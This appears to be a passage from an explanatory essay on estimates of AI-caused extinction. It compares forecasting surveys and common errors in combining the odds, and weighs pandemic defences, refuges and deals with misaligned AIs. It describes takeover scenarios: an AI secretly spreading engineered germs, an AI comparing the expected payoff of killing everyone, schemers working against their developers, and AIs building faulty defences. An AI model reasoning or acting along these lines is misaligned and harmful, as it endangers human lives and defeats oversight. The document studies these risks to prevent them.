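| AI experts (30 people for catastrophe, 29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |

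Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe suggests that extinction would follow about a fifth or a quarter of catastrophes. This is only a rough guide, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. The similarity to Greenblatt's 25% is a coincidence. He assumes a takeover, whereas the tournament's definition would also include a pandemic that somebody made with AI's help.

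*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant who thought the most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people would be difficult. The article argues that any survivors would still have to survive the AI's industrial growth. A forecaster who considered only a single attack would have left out this growth, the largest item in Greenblatt's calculation.

Events since 2022 have also made the tournament's forecasts look dated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks the 169 participants' answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. But both groups, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models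 scored much higher on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than either group expected.

This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures for AI, but it does not show that the experts' 3% is correct. Someone can predict AI test scores well and still have no idea whether a powerful AI would care about people.

Rosenberg and colleagues followed up the tournament in 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. The definition covered extinction and a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It excluded a permanent AI takeover that left eight billion people living comfortably. The worried group could therefore have put the probability of a permanent takeover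 well above 20%.

### Newer surveys

The closest successor to the tournament is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round from May and June 2026. It used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, but participants were asked for separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030.

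| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Slow progress meant that AI was still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress meant that it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Assuming rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

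None of these figures is a probability of extinction, and the summary doesn't include one. Multiplying 10% by the one-in-four ratio from the 2022 experts would give 2.5%, but that combines estimates from two panels and assumes that faster AI would not make a catastrophe more likely to kill everyone.

The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave that a 62% chance, compared with 1% or 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year. Both events could be called "AI disasters", so the probability of an AI disaster depends on which one is meant.

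*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey with an even more confusing threshold. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. A million deaths is about one in 8,200 people worldwide, so the threshold for deaths is more than 800 times lower than the panel's. The 24 risks also include inequality and environmental harm, which could reach the threshold without any AI taking power.

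Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment get higher estimates. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The mean is much higher because some people gave very high answers. Before the Harvard event, the audience's mean on a similar question was 50.5%, probably in part because people worried about AI are more likely to attend an event about it. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in the field gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One of them put extinction alone below 10%.

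*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online poll from December 2025, separated mass death from disempowerment as consequences of building artificial general intelligence. The median probability was 15% for a mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without one. Only 12 people answered the question about mass death, and even fewer answered the one about disempowerment. Of the 21 people who said what they would count as doom, about 80% did not include disempowerment. Someone who agreed with both medians would have a p(doom) of 15% under the majority's definition and 30% under the minority's.

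*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) bases its estimates on how often comparable events have happened rather than on people's opinions. By these estimates, the share of the world that AI could be expected to control is far larger than the chance that it would drive humans extinct. Choosing which events are comparable still takes judgement, and Freitas Groff describes the exercise as rough.

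### Common mistakes

**Mixing up conditional and overall odds** is probably the most common mistake. Greenblatt's 25% is conditional on a takeover. For someone who thinks a takeover is 10% likely, it becomes an overall chance of 2.5%, plus a little for failed takeovers that kill everyone. For someone who says 35%, it becomes almost 9%. One reader of Greenblatt's notes had to reread them to check whether the conclusion was conditional, and asked him to make that clearer.

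The same mistake can make human-only extinction look more likely than it is. In the illustrative calculation, nature has a 1.4% chance of surviving if a takeover kills every human. But the chance that a takeover kills every human and spares nature is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.35%. If the chance of a takeover is 20%, the overall chance of human-only extinction by this route is 0.07%.

Published lists of p(doom) often mix definitions too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano's figure of 46% next to other people's estimates of extinction, but his figure is the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. He puts the chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover at 11%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also describes a mean of 14.4% from the researcher survey as extinction risk, although the survey's question included severe disempowerment.

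**Counting one cause twice** is easy when categories overlap. Greenblatt's 15% chance that industry kills everyone is already part of his 25% chance that it kills a large share of people, so adding them to get 40% would be wrong. Suppose an AI's factories start to overheat the planet, people attack them, and the AI exterminates everyone in response. A forecaster could reasonably attribute those deaths to either industry or the struggle for power, but should count them only once.

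People can also count evidence twice. Someone who believes that kindness arises naturally in intelligent minds will give higher estimates both that the AI is kind and that aliens would offer it something in exchange for sparing humans. If they multiply the chance that the AI is unkind by the chance that aliens make no such offer, as though the two were independent, they will overestimate the chance of survival, because both hopes are less likely to come true if the belief is wrong.

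**Treating invented inputs as measurements** makes a guess look like a finding. The 1.4% for nature has two digits only because the inputs were easy to multiply. Suppose instead that between 10% and 50% of extinctions come from the takeover itself, nature survives the killing between 50% and 90% of the time, and the AI then preserves it between 1% and 30% of the time. The answer could then be anywhere from 0.05% to 13.5%. Two people can use a calculation like this to find which input they disagree about, but not to determine which of their numbers is right.

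Survey answers can mislead in a similar way when the question is unusual. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked forecasters to predict what share of panel members would later choose each level of AI progress as the best description of what had happened. The organisers at first reported the answers as the probability of each level, and corrected this after readers pointed it out, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 20% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for rapid progress while believing it had no chance of happening.

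## Deciding what difference the answer makes

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that most people should act much the same whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing human extinction. Any survivors would still have lost control of their future, and he expects much worse things to happen with the rest of the universe's resources than if humans had kept control.

For anyone who cares mainly about the long-term future, the chance that a takeover would cause extinction makes little difference to whether a plan to prevent takeovers is worth carrying out. Suppose that disempowerment alone destroys 99% of that future's value and extinction destroys all of it. Raising the chance of extinction from 10% to 90% then raises the expected loss from a takeover only from 99.1% to 99.9%. A plan that is worth carrying out to prevent a 99.9% loss is almost certainly worth carrying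 out to prevent a 99.1% loss.

But in the 2023 discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman wrote that most people care much more about whether they, their loved ones and their society will be killed than about who controls the universe's resources. Greenblatt thinks little should change if a takeover would kill 90% of people on average (about 7.4 billion) instead of 25% (about 2.1 billion). Either would be the worst disaster in history. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

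A closer decision could still depend on the death toll. Suppose governments could lower the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points by delaying advanced AI for ten years. About 650 million of the people alive today will die in that time. Suppose also, very optimistically, that the AI would have saved them all. If a takeover kills 25% of people on average, the delay saves about 205 million lives in expectation, far fewer than the 650 million it loses. If a takeover kills 90%, the delay saves about 740 million and is worth it. Someone who also cares about later generations, or about people keeping control, has a further reason to favour the delay either way.

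The public's standards suggest that the probability of extinction should matter too. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. The median answer was 30%, while the median estimate of the actual risk was 5%. If a takeover were 40% likely, increasing the chance that it kills everyone from 10% to 90% would raise the resulting extinction risk from 4% to 36%, above the median threshold.

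People may not apply the standards they state. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants about a risk to a city of a million people. These participants said preventing human extinction would become the top priority if the probability of extinction reached 9.5%, compared with 20% for other participants. But when they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education, they gave no more to preventing extinction than the others did. Convincing people that a takeover would kill everyone might therefore change their priorities less than expected.

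### Whether it is honest to say that everyone will die

Shulman also worried about honesty. Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and many people took Soares to be saying the same. Shulman thought the claim was probably false. He argued that anyone who shared his doubts but still made it would be using deceptive rhetoric to frighten people who cared more about their own survival than about the distant future. He compared this to climate activists falsely saying that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone.

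Shulman was concerned that Soares cared most about the long-term future, and that the prediction of universal death happened to push other people towards the policies Soares wanted. He didn't accuse Soares of lying, but he thought such a convenient claim needed the same checking as an inconvenient one.

Soares replied that his essay answered the narrower question of why an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them. He acknowledged that predicting everyone's death also required an argument that AI would be indifferent. He agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. Every plausible future he could see for humanity after a takeover involved something he would call death, even if aliens later revived people from stored scans. He pointed out that people who believe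 in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end.

He also doubted that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their families. Many say they do when asked, but he guessed they would change their minds on reflection.

Soares's reply defends him well against the charge of saying something he didn't believe, but it answers Shulman's point about checking less well, because Soares also said he had given the question limited attention. Shulman still disagreed about the facts. He thought an AI might spare people for trade, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would respond. A speaker who finds survivors likely can honestly say that a takeover might kill everyone and would leave any survivors powerless. That warning is less dramatic, but it doesn't require proving that an AI would show people no kindness.

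### The last one per cent

On one philosophical argument, whether a few people survive or none do could matter more than all the other deaths. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believes most people think the opposite.

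Parfit's reason is that survivors could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so extinction would prevent nearly all of the history humanity could otherwise have. He expects two groups to agree. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would regret the happy lives that were never lived. Others, who care less about total happiness than about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret that humanity never reached its greatest achievements.

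Both groups have much less reason to agree if the survivors live under an AI that prevents them from recovering. The table assumes 80-year lives, steady populations and a billion years on Earth.

| What happens | Future human lives |
|---|---|
| 8.2 billion people stay in control | About 100 million billion |
| An AI keeps 82 million people in a reserve | About 1 million billion |
| Everyone dies | None |

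The AI in the middle row has killed 99% of humanity, like Parfit's first war, but it also keeps the population from growing back. Going from the first row to the second therefore loses 99% of future lives, and going from the second to the third loses only the last 1%, which reverses Parfit's comparison. If people could otherwise have settled other planets, the lives in the reserve would be an even smaller share of the future lives that were possible.

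Over its whole history, the reserve would still hold about 125,000 times as many people as are alive today. A utilitarian who thought their lives would be good should therefore care very much whether the AI kept them alive, even though preventing the takeover would matter more. Someone who values achievement would want to know what the people in the reserve could do. They might write great novels, but they could not build a just world if an AI made all the important decisions.

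Parfit's original argument applies fully to a takeover that fails. If an AI killed 99% of people and then lost its computers, the survivors could rebuild, and saving the remaining 1% could matter more than anything else.

Some people don't think it is a loss if future people never exist. A common view, called the asymmetry, holds that there is a moral reason not to create a miserable life but none to create a happy one just for the sake of the person who would live it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued against this view, but Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, finds that his two most compelling arguments fail. Someone who holds the asymmetry can still mourn the end of art and science, but has little reason to count the missing lives in the table.

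In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about public opinion, using a catastrophe that killed 80% of people instead of Parfit's 99%. They counted only participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst.

| What British participants read | Share who thought the step to extinction was the greater difference |
|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% |
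| The outcomes and a reminder to consider the long term | 50% |
| The outcomes and a description of a long, far better future | 77% |

The first row supports Shulman, because most people seem to focus on the immediate deaths. The second gives Soares some support, because many people changed their answer once they thought about the long term. Schubert and colleagues did not ask about survivors ruled by an AI, but if the prospect of a wonderful future makes extinction seem much worse, the prospect of a future in captivity would probably have less effect.

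### What surviving nature would be worth

Many people find it comforting that forests would grow back over the cities after a nuclear war. They may value the forests and animals for themselves, or they may hope that another intelligent species will eventually take humanity's place. The second hope depends on how long the AI lasts, because another such species might need millions of years to evolve, and an AI still in power could stop it at any point. If the AI broke down soon after killing everyone, it could not interfere.

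Philosophers have long asked whether nature has value with nobody left to appreciate it. Coghlan (2014), in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, imagines that the last human, who is also the last creature able to feel anything, chooses to destroy all remaining plants and landscapes. A utilitarian who counts only the satisfaction of preferences would find nothing wrong with this. Coghlan doubts that anyone who truly found the Earth marvellous could be indifferent to its destruction just because nobody would be there to see it.

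Human-only extinction would leave billions of animals that can feel, so a utilitarian would have to count them. But people disagree about whether wild animals' lives are good on balance. A cod can lay millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of her offspring survive to replace their parents. If the rest can suffer, the sea may contain far more misery than pleasure. But most of them die so young that they may feel nothing, and some other animals, such as elephants, can live for decades among their families. The balance depends on which animals are conscious and how much a brief, painful life counts against a long one, and nobody knows how to measure either.

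Coghlan thinks the loss of elephants or gorillas would be far worse than the loss of frogs or goldfish. Someone who agrees should take little comfort if an AI preserved only ponds and insects. Twenty years of regrowth would also matter little to someone who values ancient ecosystems if the AI's industry then overheated the planet.

These disagreements affect few practical choices, because preventing a takeover protects people and lets them decide what to do about nature. They would matter more to a developer choosing what to teach an AI, because strengthening the AI's concern for wildlife but not for people could give it a reason to remove people.

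### Pandemic defences and refuges

Some measures could save lives even if they did nothing to stop an AI from taking power. Their value depends on how people would otherwise die.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes an AI that secretly infects almost everyone with engineered germs, triggers the germs with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that technology already in development would make such a clean victory much less realistic. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light (UVC) could slow an airborne disease even before anyone noticed it, and automatic testing could detect it before people fell ill.

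*Vitalik's response to AI 2027* objects that, in the scenario, AIs would design these defences. If the best AIs were all working together, they could build faulty equipment or not build it. This is a strong objection to relying on defences that a future AI invents. It applies less to filters that people install now and can test themselves, although a very capable AI might find another way to kill.

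Defences could also change what an AI decides to do. In the earlier worked example, killing everyone gave an AI a 0.56 chance of secure power, against 0.3 if it left people alive. Filters and testing that halved the chance of a successful attack would cut the 0.56 to 0.28, and the AI would then do better to leave people alive, though it might still take over.

Filters would not protect people if an AI's factories overheated the planet. With Greenblatt's estimates in the formula from the previous section, removing all risk of extinction from the takeover itself would lower the chance of extinction only from 22% to 18%. The effect on deaths could be much larger. Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average when industry doesn't kill everyone, so halving those deaths would save up to about a tenth of humanity.

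Whether it is better to make a takeover less deadly or less likely depends on what a person cares about. Suppose a takeover is 20% likely. Halving the deaths from the takeover itself would save up to about 170 million lives in expectation, while lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would save about 40 million. Someone who cares only about people alive today should prefer the first, while someone who cares mainly about the long-term future should prefer the second, because humanity would lose most of that future under an AI's rule even if people survived.

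People who doubt that AI will take over also have reason to want pandemic defences. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that if AI improves slowly, it will help people make dangerous germs well before it can reliably stop pandemics. If it improves quickly, that gap will be short, but the risk of a takeover will be higher. Pandemic defences could therefore be useful at either speed, against human attackers if progress is slow and against an AI if it is fast.

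Refuges would help in fewer situations. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* compares them to nuclear bunkers, which a sensible person might build while also trying to prevent a war. The comparison works if the AI eventually fails, since a nuclear war also ends. If the AI killed nearly everyone and broke down after five years, people with ten years of food could come out and rebuild. But an AI that stayed in control could search for bunkers indefinitely. Refuges are therefore mainly a way to prevent extinction if the AI later breaks down.

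### Deals that make killing unnecessary

A deal could give an AI a better option than killing people. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on misaligned AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Developers might offer such an AI something in return for revealing its aims and helping to stop more dangerous AIs built later, which would help prevent a takeover if it worked.

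AIs powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't accept this kind of deal, according to a summary of *Making deals with early schemers*. An AI with a good chance of taking over might want a large share of control over the future, plus compensation for the risk that people would break their word.

An AI would have reason to worry about that risk. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans have so much control over AIs that an AI may struggle to tell whether an offer is real. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests favouring deals that both sides can complete soon and verify, so that less depends on long-term promises.

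In the earlier example, an AI would accept a deal worth 0.7 only if it thought people were more than 80% likely to keep their word. Paying half at once would lower that bar. Even if the AI put the chance at 70%, the offer would be worth

0.35 + 0.7 × 0.35 ≈ 0.6,

which is more than the 0.56 it could expect from killing everyone. But people would then have to trust the AI, which could take the first payment and attack anyway. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* says that a promise not to kill people seems impossible to verify. It also raises the question of whom people would be negotiating with, and whether AI models want anything at all.

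Deals are therefore most promising with weak AIs, whose cooperation people can check. Even an unreliable deal with a strong AI might save lives if the AI would otherwise have to eliminate humanity, but people would give up some power for a promise they could not enforce.

### Watching how much AI still needs people

An AI might also spare people because it needed their work. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines when a misaligned AI far stronger than humanity would still not cause a catastrophe. It first considers an AI that humans can credibly punish, then one that is too strong to punish but must compete with rivals for what humans produce, and then one with no rivals. The outlook is worst when a powerful AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future.

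Governments could try to preserve an AI's reason to keep humans alive by reserving some essential jobs for people, such as repairing chipmaking machines. An AI might need only a small part of humanity, so this policy would protect the species better than it would protect most people. Companies would also lose money by not automating those jobs, and a country that refused to adopt the policy could pull ahead.

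For any of this to work, someone would have to know how close AI was to being self-sufficient. Cotra suggests asking how a misaligned AI would become self-sufficient and watching for models that take steps toward it. An AI that secretly arranged its own power supply or gained control of a robot factory would be a clear warning. She expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are still essential.

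Tracking how close AI is to running its own industry could show when other measures were about to stop working, though it would not save anyone by itself. Once AI can run its own industry, people can no longer count on being needed, and those in refuges can no longer expect the AI to break down. Cotra warns against waiting for that point before trying to align and control AI, because an AI could take over while it still depended on people for physical work.
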